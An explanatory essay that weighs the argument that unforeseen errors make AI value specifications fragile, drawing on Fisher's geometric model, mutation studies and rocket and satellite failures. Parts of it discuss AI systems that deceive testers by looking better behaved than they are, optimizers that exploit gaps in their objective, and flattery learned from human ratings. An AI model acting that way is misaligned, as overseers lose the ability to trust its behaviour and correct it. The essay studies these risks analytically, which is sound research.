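# Whether unknown failure modes make complex value specifications fragile

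## The argument and the terms it uses

According to the argument from unknown failure modes, the people who build a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system will overlook something, and what they overlook will probably hurt more than it helps, so serious concern is reasonable before anyone can say what will go wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a short version of the argument in February 2023 on Bankless, a podcast about cryptocurrency. He is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems to the goals people intend for them. He said that nobody should be surprised when a person building a rocket for the first time is wrong about something, but that it would be surprising if the error made the rocket fly twice as high on half the fuel and steer more easily than its builder had feared.

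Ryan Sean Adams, one of the hosts, had asked Yudkowsky whether a good outcome was possible and what it would look like. Yudkowsky replied that it would look like him being wrong. He compared AI developers to a team that is writing a new operating system, has heard of computer security and doubts that it is all that hard. He said such a team has effectively zero chance of producing a secure system. He saw no route to success in his own understanding of the problem, so hope had to come from his being wrong in a way that meant the problem was easier than he thought. He used the rocket analogy to show how rarely mistakes turn out to be of that kind.

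In a 2021 chat, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities roughly as broad as a person's), Yudkowsky wrote of a "positive model violation", or miracle. In plainer terms, this is a favourable surprise, an unmodelled factor that makes the problem easier than expected. An unmodelled factor is anything that affects how a system behaves and that its designers did not take into account. For example, a rocket's designers would have a favourable surprise if they discovered that air resists the rocket far less than their equations predicted. Calm weather at launch would only be ordinary good luck, because the crew's plans allowed for that possibility.

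The other host, David Hoffman, offered the usual alternative, that the rocket blows up. Yudkowsky went further and said that this rocket ignites the atmosphere. He was alluding to an early worry in the Manhattan Project that a nuclear explosion might set off fusion in the nitrogen of the air. The scientists ran the calculations, judged the danger extremely unlikely and rightly went ahead.

### Unknown failures, uncertain failures and attacks

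In one answer, Yudkowsky used an operating system, a rocket and a burning atmosphere as examples. They illustrate different dangers, and reasoning that applies to one does not necessarily apply to the others.

The rocket stands for unknown failure modes, which are ways of going wrong that nobody on the project has thought of. Nobody can put a probability on any one of them, since that would require naming it. The most anyone can do is ask how often similar designs have had unforeseen problems.

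The possibility that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere was a known failure mode of unknown probability. Physicists could name the mechanism, write down the equations and refine their estimate until they trusted it. AI research has many dangers like this. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of difficulties first published in 2022, Yudkowsky describes a system that changes its outward behaviour to look better behaved to its programmers than it is. Researchers can look for such deception, build small versions of it in the laboratory and argue about the odds. Yudkowsky also uses it to guess at problems nobody has noticed yet. He supposes that deception is a typical problem of superintelligence (AI that outperforms all of humanity at every intellectual task), in the sense that half of such problems appear earlier as systems improve. The other half would then appear only once systems can already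 deceive the people testing them. This conclusion depends on the assumption that deception is typical, which Yudkowsky offers as a guess made in ignorance.

The danger to the operating system is deliberate attack. Attackers search for flaws, so one that ordinary use would expose once in a billion operations may cause trouble on the first day. The track record of designs that have not been attacked is therefore a poor guide to how a design will fare under attack. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized in Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, accordingly treats misuse as a separate category of risk.

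Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, thinks the security comparison does not belong in the argument. Pope grants that a bad enough failure would create a hostile AI, but says that this future adversary cannot sabotage the research people are doing now, and that the sensible aim is to avoid creating it. This seems right about most accidents in training. However, a system that searches very hard for whatever scores well on its objective may find a gap in the objective about as reliably as an attacker would, even with no ill will. Optimization pressure is how hard a system searches in this way, and under enough of it an innocent omission starts to resemble a security hole.

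### The premises

Yudkowsky never set the argument out in steps on the podcast. Put together from what he said there and from MIRI's writings, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The designers of a powerful AI system will be wrong about something that affects its behaviour.
2. Unmodelled factors harm a design more often than they help it.
3. Human flourishing is a narrow target: the acceptable outcomes are few compared with the outcomes that the process of building AI could produce.
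4. Nobody will be able to undo the first serious failure or learn from it.

Therefore failure is likely, even if nobody can name the mechanism.

Almost everyone accepts premise 1, and Yudkowsky readily applies it to himself. On its own, the premise gives little reason to think complex value specifications are fragile, since every large engineering project has contained mistakes and most bridges still stand.

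Premise 2, the error asymmetry, is the claim made in the rocket remark. (Pope disputes whether the person who is wrong in the analogy should be the rocket's builder or an outside critic.) The premise covers the direction of an error's effect but not its size. A rocket that reaches 99% of its planned height has been hurt by some error, but it may still put its satellite into a usable orbit. The step from "errors usually hurt" to "failure is likely" requires harm big enough to miss the target, which depends on how large the target is.

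Premise 3 usually rests on two separate claims. Complexity of value is the claim that what people care about has no short description. Value fragility is the claim that a future strongly optimized for slightly wrong values would be worth little by the right ones. The first could be true and the second false. A novel, for example, has no short description either, but it can still be worth reading with many misprints. The evidence for fragility is contested.

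*The Problem* (MIRI, 2025) argues that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people, and that most of the states of the world it might try to bring about would be incompatible with human life. It adds that not knowing the details doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely, just as a lottery ticket doesn't have even odds because it will either win or lose. This comparison works against anyone who assumes even odds out of ignorance. It is weaker against someone who thinks training favours human-like goals, because a training process with a strong enough preference could produce them quite often even if they are a small share of the possible goals. Counting possible goals gives a probability only with some account of how training selects among them.

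It is also unclear which target is meant. "Flourishing" is demanding, but Yudkowsky sets a very low bar in *AGI Ruin*, where he would accept a powerful and useful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. On the podcast, he doubted that anyone knows how to make an AI copy a strawberry, identical down to its cells, without destroying the world as a side effect, and that task doesn't involve the subtleties of morality. Many more outcomes count as survival than as flourishing, so evidence that human values are intricate does not show that survival is hard to secure. Even if a critic shows that survival is easy, people might still not live well.

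Premise 4 is the one-try condition, and Yudkowsky attributes nearly all of the danger to it. He does not think the problem is impossible, and writes in *AGI Ruin* that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which of their ideas were any good. He gives an example from neural networks, where for decades most researchers used a complicated and fragile function, the sigmoid, before the field adopted a far simpler one that works much better. Researchers with a textbook from the future would have used the simpler function from the start. Without such a textbook, he expects the first dangerous system to rely on many methods that are needlessly complicated and fragile in the same way. Unknown failure modes enter the argument because nobody can list everything that has to be right the first time.

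By its author's account, the argument depends most on premise 4. Without it, the remaining premises fairly describe ordinary engineering, in which early rockets explode, people find out why, and later rockets fly. Premise 3 is the next most important because it gives the size of the asymmetry, which premise 2 does not, and a reason to expect that asymmetry in AI specifically. Premise 2 alone would have to rely on an analogy with rockets.

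The argument concludes that the specification fails, which is a weaker claim than extinction. Concluding extinction requires a further claim about an AI's power, which is the starting point of the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As summarized in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book's explicit premises are that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, that it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and that all existing plans to prevent this will fail. The argument from unknown failure modes offers support for the second and third premises but has no bearing on the first.

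### Ways of specifying values

A value specification defines what an AI system should aim for. It may be a written rule, a reward function, or a collection of training examples and human ratings. Designers can leave things out of any of these.

One example of a written rule comes from the constitution in which the AI company Anthropic sets out the values its Claude models should have. The rule requires a model to follow certain hard constraints even when it considers them unethical. In its published assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that this was the first of its models to criticize the rule.

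A reward function is a formula that turns what a system does into a score. In the board game Go, the score can simply be whether the system won. Pope points out that because this objective is simple and exactly known, DeepMind could train its program AlphaGo Zero on any number of simulated games, without human games. Few things people want are as easy to specify. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language, and rewarding more complex machines when people are happy. A smile here is a proxy, a measurable or written stand-in for what people really want. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful system trained this way would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Pope doubts that Hibbard's scheme would work, but does not accept this objection either. He argues that rewards shape a system's habits of thought during training,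 and that realistic systems do not simply go on to maximize the reward itself. This disagreement matters to the wider argument because it affects how much harm we should expect from a gap in a reward function.

The third method is to have people rate a model's answers and train the model to give answers they would rate highly. MIRI's researchers list flattery and a preference for style over substance among the predictable results. Yudkowsky argues further that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a model that learns their ratings perfectly will learn the errors too. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not fix this, because averaging removes random errors but not systematic ones.

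### How developers train current models

Current language models get their aims from a mixture of these methods, in two broad stages. In pretraining, a neural network (a very large array of adjustable numbers) repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers after each batch of predictions to make the right continuation more likely. According to Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026), Claude Opus 5 was trained on more than ten trillion tokens, or word fragments.

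In post-training, the next stage, developers use feedback on the model's answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives scores, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Anthropic describes the post-training of Claude Sonnet 5.5 as substantial and intended to produce an effective assistant whose behaviour fits the values in the constitution. According to Heise's account of the 2026 safety report, developers also increasingly use this stage to make models more capable, so it now shapes both what a model can do and what it aims at.

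Even a written rule influences the model's aims largely through training, because developers do not insert the constitution into the network as instructions it must obey. MIRI's researchers say that developers grow AI systems and do not design them. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, who said that people designed only the learning algorithm, which is a bit like designing the principle of evolution.

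An unmodelled factor can therefore enter at two points. The designers may train for the wrong thing, which is a failure of outer alignment. Or they may train for the right thing and get a system that pursues something else, which is a failure of inner alignment. MIRI's researchers consider the inner problem more basic, because the choice of goal matters only once developers can reliably give a system the goal they choose. The rocket analogy fits the outer problem better, because a rocket engineer's mistake is usually in a drawing, a calculation or a part that somebody chose, whereas a trained network can acquire a flaw that nobody chose.

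## Why an unforeseen error usually harms a finely adjusted design

The error asymmetry also has a mathematical form, from evolutionary biology. In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher calculated how often a random change would improve an organism already suited to its surroundings. The calculation is not specific to living things, and he illustrated it with a microscope. Suppose someone takes a microscope in sharp focus and moves, tilts or reshapes every lens at random. Large changes will hardly ever sharpen the image. Changes much smaller than the smallest adjustments the maker makes on purpose should sharpen it almost exactly half the time.

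### Fisher's geometric model

In the model, a design is a point in n-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each number that describes it, such as the position or curvature of a lens. One point is the best possible design, the optimum, and a design performs worse the farther it lies from that point. The current design is a distance d from the optimum. An unforeseen error moves it a distance r in a random direction.

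The error could also move the optimum instead of the design. Fisher pointed out that the geometry is the same whether the organism or its environment changes, so the model applies to an engineer's wrong assumption about the air as well as to a badly machined fin.

Every design better than the present one lies inside a sphere centred on the optimum, with the present design on its surface. A tiny step from the surface is about as likely to lead inside the sphere as outside it, because a small patch of a sphere is nearly flat. On a longer step, the surface curves away and more of the possible directions lead outside. A step longer than the sphere's diameter, 2d, cannot end inside. In three dimensions, an error a tenth as large as the distance to the optimum (r/d = 0.1) still improves the design 47.5% of the time.

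A random error is much less likely to improve a design with many settings than one with few. Imagine a design with 10,000 settings, each one unit away from its ideal value, and an error that shifts every setting by a tenth of a unit, up or down at random. About half the settings improve. But the design's squared distance from the optimum is the sum of the squared distances for each setting. A setting that improves reduces that sum by 0.19 (its square drops from 1 to 0.81), while a setting that gets worse adds 0.21 (from 1 to 1.21). The design therefore ends up closer to the optimum only if more than 5,250 settings improve. The chance of that is the same as the chance of getting more than 5,250 heads in 10,000 coin tosses, which is less than one in a million. With only 100 settings, 53 improvements are enough, and that is fairly common.

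For large n, the chance that a random error improves the design is approximately

1 − Φ(r√n / 2d)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, that lies below a point x standard deviations above the mean. Hwang, Park and Krug (2016), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, give an equivalent formula. It comes from comparing two lengths. The error has to carry the design toward the optimum by more than r²/2d, to make up for its sideways movement. But a random error in n dimensions typically moves the design only about r/√n toward or away from the optimum. With r/d = 0.1, the numbers are:

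| Dimensions (n) | Movement toward the optimum needed | Typical movement toward or away | Chance of improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.005d | 0.01d | 31% |
| 2,500 | 0.005d | 0.002d | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.005d | 0.001d | about 1 in 3.5 million |

Fisher also accounted for the size of the effects. In the 100-dimension case, his figures imply that the total damage from harmful changes is more than three and a half times the total benefit from helpful ones. The ratio is 13 when the changes are twice as large and 236 when they are four times as large.

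However, near-certain harm can still be slight. In a space of many dimensions, an error with r/d = 0.1 increases the distance from the optimum by about 0.5% on average. With 10,000 dimensions, it almost always makes the design worse, and almost always by less than 1%. Adding dimensions makes the direction of the effect predictable without making the effect large. The effect is large only when the error is large compared with the remaining distance, which can easily happen when a design is already very close to its optimum.

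### What biologists have measured

Biologists can test parts of this by causing mutations or letting them build up, then measuring how well the carriers survive and reproduce. In dengue virus, 8–12% of mutations were lethal, 25–28% were significantly harmful and only 0.5–1.5% were significantly helpful, according to *Principles of dengue virus evolvability derived from genotype-fitness maps*. That is more than twenty harmful or lethal mutations for every helpful one. The rest, roughly six in ten, had no detectable effect, which the rocket analogy doesn't allow for. *Systematic Mapping of Protein Mutational Space by Prolonged Drift* studied a single protein and found that about two thirds of the 1,957 possible one-letter DNA changes that alter it were harmful. *The distribution of fitness effects of new mutations* (Eyre-Walker and Keightley, 2007) reviewed work on many species and concluded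 that helpful mutations are rare in general.

These figures show that the asymmetry exists, but Fisher's model also implies that it should weaken as an organism gets farther from its optimum. Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007), in *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, tested this with a virus that infects bacteria. They bred some lines in populations so small that chance overwhelmed natural selection, and the fitness of these lines fell to about 1/300 of that of the best lines. They then mutated viruses from three high-fitness and three low-fitness populations and compared 50 parents with 50 offspring in each. They estimated that 16% of the mutations in the low-fitness populations were helpful, compared with none in the high-fitness ones. When each low-fitness population was analyzed separately, the result was statistically significant in only two of the three. The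 typical size of a mutation's effect hardly differed between the two groups.

*Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution* (2024) reports that as *E. coli* adapted to the laboratory over 50,000 generations, helpful mutations became much rarer, while the share of harmful mutations changed little.

Helpful mutations could be rare because organisms have very many dimensions or because most mutations are too large. *Adaptive mutation of biochemical reaction constants* (2007) analyses a version of the model in which each mutation alters only one trait. A small change to one trait helps about half the time, so in this version helpful mutations can be rare only if most mutations overshoot, meaning they are large compared with the improvement still available. Someone who wants to apply the model elsewhere would need to know which explanation is correct.

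Thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*), a small weed that geneticists use as a standard plant, is the awkward case. After an experiment around 2002, researchers suggested that as many as half of its spontaneous mutations are helpful. Keightley and Lynch (2003) replied in *Toward a Realistic Model of Mutations Affecting Fitness* that other experiments and molecular evidence pointed to the vast majority being harmful. But *Quantifying natural seasonal variation in mutation parameters with mutation accumulation lines* brings together nine later or related trials of mutant lines from one founder plant, and these found no decline in average fitness.

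More recently, Stearns, Zhou and Fenster (2025), in *Scaling the fitness effects of mutations*, planted 5,520 seedlings in a field in Maryland. The average mutation had an effect close to zero in a line from Missouri and a slightly positive one in a line from Cape Verde that grew poorly at the site. This difference fits Fisher's model, since the worse-adapted plants gained more. But the statistical method could estimate only the average effect and its spread, not how many mutations were helpful. The plants had also gone through several generations of breeding, which removes lethal and very harmful mutations, and the lethal ones matter most for an argument about catastrophic errors.

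The analogy between mutations and engineering mistakes is also loose. Natural selection has had a very long time to tune organisms, and perhaps to make them tolerate common copying errors, while a new machine has been through no such process.

### Why errors that average zero still have a cost

Fisher's model gives a second, simpler reason to expect harm. Assuming that performance falls with the square of the distance from the optimum, Hwang and colleagues use algebra to split the effect of a random change into two parts. The first is a gain if the change points toward the optimum and a loss if it points away, and it averages zero over many random changes. The second is a loss of r², where r is the size of the change, whatever its direction.

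This is a case of Jensen's inequality. If a curve bends downward throughout, the average of its values at several points is never higher than its value at the average of those points. Performance that peaks at some best setting bends downward around that peak, so errors that average out to zero still lower performance on average.

For example, suppose a loaf of bread scores 100 − x², where x is how many degrees the oven is from the ideal temperature. A loaf baked at the ideal temperature scores 100. If the oven is 3 degrees too hot half the time and 3 degrees too cool the other half, the average error is zero, but every loaf scores 91.

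If the oven is instead set 5 degrees too hot, it scores 75 when its temperature is steady. The same 3-degree errors make it either 2 or 8 degrees too hot, with scores of 96 and 36. Half the errors now raise the score by 21 points, but the other half lower it by 39, so the average is 66, again a loss of 9. Errors that are as likely to help as to harm can therefore still do more harm than good overall.

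The loss grows with the square of the error. An error of 6 degrees would lower the score by 36 points, while an error of a third of a degree would lower it by about a tenth of a point. Errors most reliably lower the score close to a smooth peak, but small errors there lower it very little. They matter to a builder only if the peak is steep.

The inequality also reverses where the curve bends upward. Many performance curves flatten out far from the peak, because performance can't fall below zero. On a standard bell-shaped curve, a design three standard deviations from the peak performs at 1.1% of the maximum. An error of one standard deviation moves it to either 13.5% or 0.03%. If both directions are equally likely, the average is 6.8%, about six times what it was before. A design that is already failing can therefore lose little from an unforeseen error and may gain much more. Jensen's inequality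 thus supports the error asymmetry only for designs that work, and is an argument against it when a design mostly doesn't.

### When every part must work

Some systems fail more abruptly than a smooth curve implies, because they work only if every part works. Engineers call these series systems. In old strings of Christmas lights, for example, one dead bulb darkens the whole string. If the parts fail independently, the chance that the system works is the product of the parts' individual chances of working. A system with 100 parts that each work 99% of the time works about 37% of the time. With 1,000 such parts, the chance is about one in 23,000. For a 100-part system to work 99% of the time, each part's failure rate can be no more than about one in 10,000.

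In such a system, good surprises don't offset bad ones. A valve that seals twice as tightly as it has to doesn't make up for a cracked fuel line. Most good surprises bring no benefit, while any sufficiently bad one makes the whole system fail. This is probably the purest form of the error asymmetry, and unlike in Fisher's model, a single error can cause great harm.

This model's weakness is its premise that every part is necessary. An orchestra can still play without one violinist, so anyone who uses the model has to show that the premise holds for each kind of system.

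The 37% also depends on the parts failing independently. If all 100 parts tended to fail on the same occasions, such as in extreme cold, the system would work nearly 99% of the time. Multiplying the parts' individual reliabilities can therefore exaggerate the danger considerably.

### Margins, redundancy and feedback

Engineers have long known that they overlook things, and one way they allow for this is to build in a safety margin, so that a part can miss its intended value by some amount and still do its job. Suppose a system has 100 parts, each with an error that follows a bell curve, and fails if any part goes outside its tolerance. The system works 76% of the time when the tolerance is three standard deviations, and more than 99% of the time when it is four. In Fisher's picture, a margin turns the target from a point into a ball. An error may still move the design away from the centre,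 but the design works as long as it stays inside the ball.

A safety margin can protect against causes that nobody thought of, as long as they act through a quantity the designers did consider. A bridge built to carry twice its expected load will survive heavier lorries, weaker steel than the supplier promised and a snowfall that the designer forgot about, since all of these act through the ratio of load to strength. But extra strength in the deck does not help if the riverbank under the bridge slides away.

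Redundancy means having more than one part for the same job. If each of the 100 parts in the series system has a backup, and a pair fails only when both copies fail, the chance of success rises from 37% to 99%. This calculation again assumes that failures are independent, which here makes the design look more reliable than it is. If one failure in ten comes from a cause that disables both copies at once, the chance of success drops to about 90%, and the system fails about ten times as often as it would if failures were independent. An unmodelled factor is rather likely to be a shared cause of this kind, because the people who overlooked it in designing the part also overlooked it in designing the backup.

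Feedback comes closest to handling errors that no one has identified. A thermostat compares the temperature with the setting and corrects the difference, whether someone left a window open or the sun came out. A controller that cancels nine tenths of every disturbance reduces r tenfold. In Fisher's model with 10,000 dimensions, lowering r/d from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the chance of improvement from one in several million to 31% and cuts the average harm a hundredfold.

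But feedback can't correct an error in what it measures or in what it aims at. If the thermometer is next to a lamp, the thermostat will keep the room too cold, and a more powerful cooling system will only get it there faster. This limit matters for value specifications because they play the role of the thermostat's setting. Good control helps a system reach what its designers specified, whether or not they specified the right thing.

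### Errors that are not random

Fisher's model covers undirected changes, and its most striking numbers depend heavily on that condition. With 10,000 dimensions and r/d = 0.1, a random error almost never helps. But if errors lean toward the optimum by an average of a tenth of their length, nearly every error becomes an improvement, because the lean supplies 0.01d of movement toward the optimum and only 0.005d is needed. A lean of a twentieth gives even odds. As the number of dimensions grows, random variation is less able to offset a consistent tendency, whether toward the optimum or away from it.

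Real errors are often biased in one direction. If a cautious builder has made every wall thicker than it needs to be, an oversight that makes the walls thinner may well bring the design closer to its optimum. A team under pressure to cut costs will tend to err the other way, toward walls that are too thin. The errors an optimizer finds by searching for gaps in its objective aren't random either. So the formula can't replace knowledge of where a project's errors come from.

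Errors also interact. Hwang and colleagues found that a mutation can be helpful or harmful depending on which other mutations are present. Two large improvements can together overshoot the optimum. For example, if two engineers independently correct a rocket that drifts to the left, it may then drift to the right. An error that would harm an intact design can also help a damaged one by partly compensating for the damage, which is how Silander and colleagues interpret the helpful mutations in their weakened viruses.

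The model is also limited because it assumes a single best combination of traits, as *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* notes, whereas most engineering problems have several good solutions. A design can therefore be far from one good solution and still be good. But a random step in a large space is unlikely to land on another good solution unless good solutions are common, and a model with one peak can't show how common they are.

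### Applying the models to a real design

Applying any of this outside biology requires estimating how close the design is to its optimum, which is hard even for organisms. *Analysis and Optimization of Probabilities of Beneficial Mutation and Crossover Recombination* (2025) cites this difficulty as a reason Fisher's geometric approach has had limited practical use.

Fisher's argument also poses a problem for Yudkowsky's rocket analogy. The builder has never built a rocket before, and a first attempt in an unfamiliar field is presumably far from the best possible rocket, where lucky errors should be most common. A defender of the analogy could reply that the builder has still tuned the rocket to the air and the fuel as he understands them. The design is close to its optimum on paper, and a wrong belief about the air means that the true optimum is somewhere else.

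This reply seems right but incomplete, because a wrong belief can also change the height of the peak. If air resistance is lower than expected, the rocket still flies higher than planned, even though its shape is no longer ideal. Fisher's model keeps the height of the peak fixed, so we can't use it to estimate how often conditions turn out better than the builder expected, which we could learn only from a record of actual projects.

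The number of dimensions is just as easy to get wrong, because some properties of a design don't affect its performance. The colour of a camera's case, for example, has no effect on the photographs. If only 100 of a design's 10,000 settings affect its performance, the chance of improvement in the earlier example is 31%, not one in several million. The effective number also depends on how the parts connect. *The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies phylogenetically across animals* distinguishes the total number of traits in an organism from the number that a single mutation affects. Similarly, engineers who divide a machine into separate modules are trying to limit how many parts a single change can affect, since a mistake that stays inside one module has fewer chances to upset something else.

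The size of an error is meaningful only relative to the distance to the optimum and the tolerance around it. An engineer can measure all three in nanometres for a telescope mirror, but it is not obvious what unit would work for a value specification. A written rule that lacks an exception and a set of ratings from people who like flattery both contain errors, but there is no common scale for comparing those errors with each other or with the remaining distance to the optimum.

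## What unforeseen factors have done in past engineering projects

Rocket launches are unusually good for testing the error asymmetry because they are hard to hide and a payload either reaches its planned orbit or doesn't. The Space Review's *First flight facts* covers 29 rockets that first flew between January 1980 and March 2002 and did not derive directly from an existing rocket. Fourteen of them (48%) failed on their first flight, compared with about 6% of all launches since 1980.

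### First flights and later flights

First flights failed 33% of the time for established companies and 73% of the time for newcomers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, reached similar figures for the same period. Its *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) records 8 failures in 11 attempts by developers with no earlier successful launch, and 5 in 18 by experienced developers. The newcomers are the closer comparison for Yudkowsky's first-time builder, but 11 flights is a very small sample. A worked example in the FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, a later draft, counts the first two flights of each new vehicle and gives a lower failure rate for new operators, 19 in 67 flights. The FAA also grouped flights by whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was new, and in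 the worst group 10 of 14 flights failed.

Seradata's *Analysis and Data* (2013) follows 22 new rockets through their first five flights. Some flew fewer than five times, either because they were too recent or because their owners gave up on them. Part of the improvement could therefore come from bad designs dropping out of the data. To control for this, the last column of the table includes only the 12 rockets that flew all five times.

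| Flight | Failures, all rockets | Failures, the 12 rockets that flew five times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 11 of 22 (50%) | 6 of 12 |
| Second | 6 of 20 (30%) | 3 of 12 |
| Third | 2 of 15 (13%) | 2 of 12 |
| Fourth | 2 of 13 (15%) | 1 of 12 |
| Fifth | 1 of 12 (8%) | 1 of 12 |

The same rockets became more reliable, so most of the early failures probably came from faults the builders could find and remove rather than from the general danger of launching rockets.

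Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, found a much lower rate of 15 failures in 151 first and second flights. They included only experienced developers and counted an existing rocket with a new engine or upper stage as new. Fisher's model would predict a lower rate because a modified rocket is a smaller step from a working design, but the developers' experience could also explain it.

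Cross and Vesely also report that new rockets have failed far more often than their engineers' risk calculations predicted. Those calculations usually describe a mature vehicle and leave out much of the risk from design errors, poor quality control and faulty installation. Williams, Ross and Nieberding found that human mistakes, not unreliable parts, were the main root causes of past launch failures. This is fairly direct evidence that unmodelled factors do more harm than good. However, a risk calculation is largely a list of ways to fail, and omitting one can only make the estimate too optimistic.

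Launch statistics also can't show how often errors help, because a rocket with unexpectedly good engines counts the same as one that barely reached orbit. They do show how often errors are bad enough to ruin a flight. Of the first orbital attempts of rocket families since Sputnik, 25 succeeded, 2 partially succeeded and 21 failed, according to another article in The Space Review. The builders of the successful rockets were surely wrong about something too. So a new rocket whose builders are wrong about something seems to have roughly even odds of failing on its first flight, and a beginner's rocket seems more likely to fail than that.

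New rockets still fail more often than established ones. Seradata's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* reports that only 8 of 259 orbital launches failed in 2024, but Kulu's *Small Launchers* (2025) puts the failure rate of maiden flights at roughly half. Some developers, including SpaceX with its Starship, deliberately accept early failures.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5, a new heavy rocket for the European Space Agency, broke up about 40 seconds after liftoff on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry's report, traced the loss to software performing a function the rocket no longer needed.

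Ariane 5 steered by an inertial reference system, which works out orientation and speed from gyroscopes and accelerometers. The system was almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Part of its software aligned it before launch, and on Ariane 4 this program kept running for a while after lift-off so that, if the countdown stopped in the last few seconds, the crew could restart it without a new alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. The feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the engineers left it in, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

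The failure then unfolded in five steps:

1. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so a number in the alignment program grew far larger than anyone had expected.
2. The program tried to convert this number from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. The number didn't fit, and the conversion produced an error.
3. The specification required the unit to shut down after any error of this kind. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had already shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason.
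4. The main unit sent out a diagnostic pattern as it failed. The rocket's central computer treated the pattern as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. The force of the air tore the boosters loose, which triggered the self-destruct system.

The engineers had looked for this type of error. They identified seven variables that might overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Easterbrook notes in *Bugs in the Space Program* (2005) that the analysis behind this belief was for Ariane 4.

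Two standard protections against unforeseen errors therefore failed together. The engineers had worked out the safety margin for a different rocket. The backup guarded against a random fault in one unit, but not a mistake in the software that both units ran. Testing also missed the problem, because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification and the full flight simulations used simulated units instead of real ones. Lions concluded that a ground test using Ariane 5's predicted accelerations would have exposed the fault.

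The higher horizontal speed was a normal part of the flight, and the calculation that overflowed had no purpose after lift-off, so the error was harmless in itself. It destroyed the rocket because of a rule about how to respond to errors. If the unit had instead carried on with its best estimate, as Lions suggested such units could, the rocket might well have reached orbit.

### Spacecraft sign errors

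A sign error is a reversal, such as when a programmer enters a minus for a plus or a technician mounts a sensor upside down. Paul Cheng, an engineer at The Aerospace Corporation, told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that sign errors are the most common cause of spacecraft failure. According to Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?*, one destroyed Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray telescope that cost $273 million. The telescope launched in February 2016 and lasted less than six weeks.

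The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) from JAXA, the Japanese space agency, reconstructs what happened. On 26 March, Hitomi turned towards a new target. After a turn, it normally corrected for slight drift in its gyroscopes by checking its position against the stars. This time the correction apparently failed, which left the software with a badly wrong estimate of the drift. The software calculated that the satellite was rotating when it was not, and used spinning wheels inside the satellite to cancel the supposed rotation. This set the satellite turning. Momentum built up in the wheels until Hitomi switched to an emergency mode and fired its thrusters to stop the spin. The thruster settings were wrong, so the satellite spun faster until its solar panels broke off.

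Spaceflight Now's *Attitude control failures led to break-up of Japanese astronomy satellite* reports that controllers had changed those settings on 28 February to allow for the way Hitomi's mass had shifted when it extended part of its structure. According to Communications of the ACM, a programmer edited the table of settings by hand, and nobody had told the programmer to make six negative numbers positive.

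Cheng and his colleague Peter Carian think Hitomi would easily have survived its other problems. Reversing a correction is worse than leaving it out, because a satellite that needs to turn 10 degrees left but turns 10 degrees right ends up 20 degrees off. If its control system keeps trying to correct the error, each attempt increases it. In Fisher's terms, this is a very large error that points directly away from the optimum.

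Many sign errors happen when two groups each do correct work that doesn't fit together. In 1999, engineers turned a magnetic coil around to make it fit in the TERRIERS satellite but didn't tell the programmers, and the satellite became uncontrollable. SKIPPER, a US-Russian satellite, passed its ground tests in 1995 with a simulated solar array. The real array's wiring was backwards, so in space it drained the battery it was supposed to charge.

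### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers had predicted an explosion of about 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tons of TNT, but it produced one of 15 megatons.

The bomb was meant to fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Tritium is radioactive and awkward to store, so the designers used a solid compound of lithium and deuterium and relied on the explosion to make the tritium. When a neutron hits a lithium-6 atom, the atom splits into tritium and helium. About 40% of the bomb's lithium was lithium-6. Nearly all the rest was lithium-7, which the designers treated as inert. They expected it to absorb a neutron and become lithium-8, which takes about a second to decay, too long to matter in an explosion that lasts millionths of a second.

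But fusion produces very fast neutrons, and when one of these hits lithium-7, it can break the atom into tritium, helium and another neutron. So more than half the lithium turned out to be extra fuel. The additional tritium fused and released more fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium surrounding the fuel. Uranium fission supplied roughly 10 of the 15 megatons and most of the radioactive fallout.

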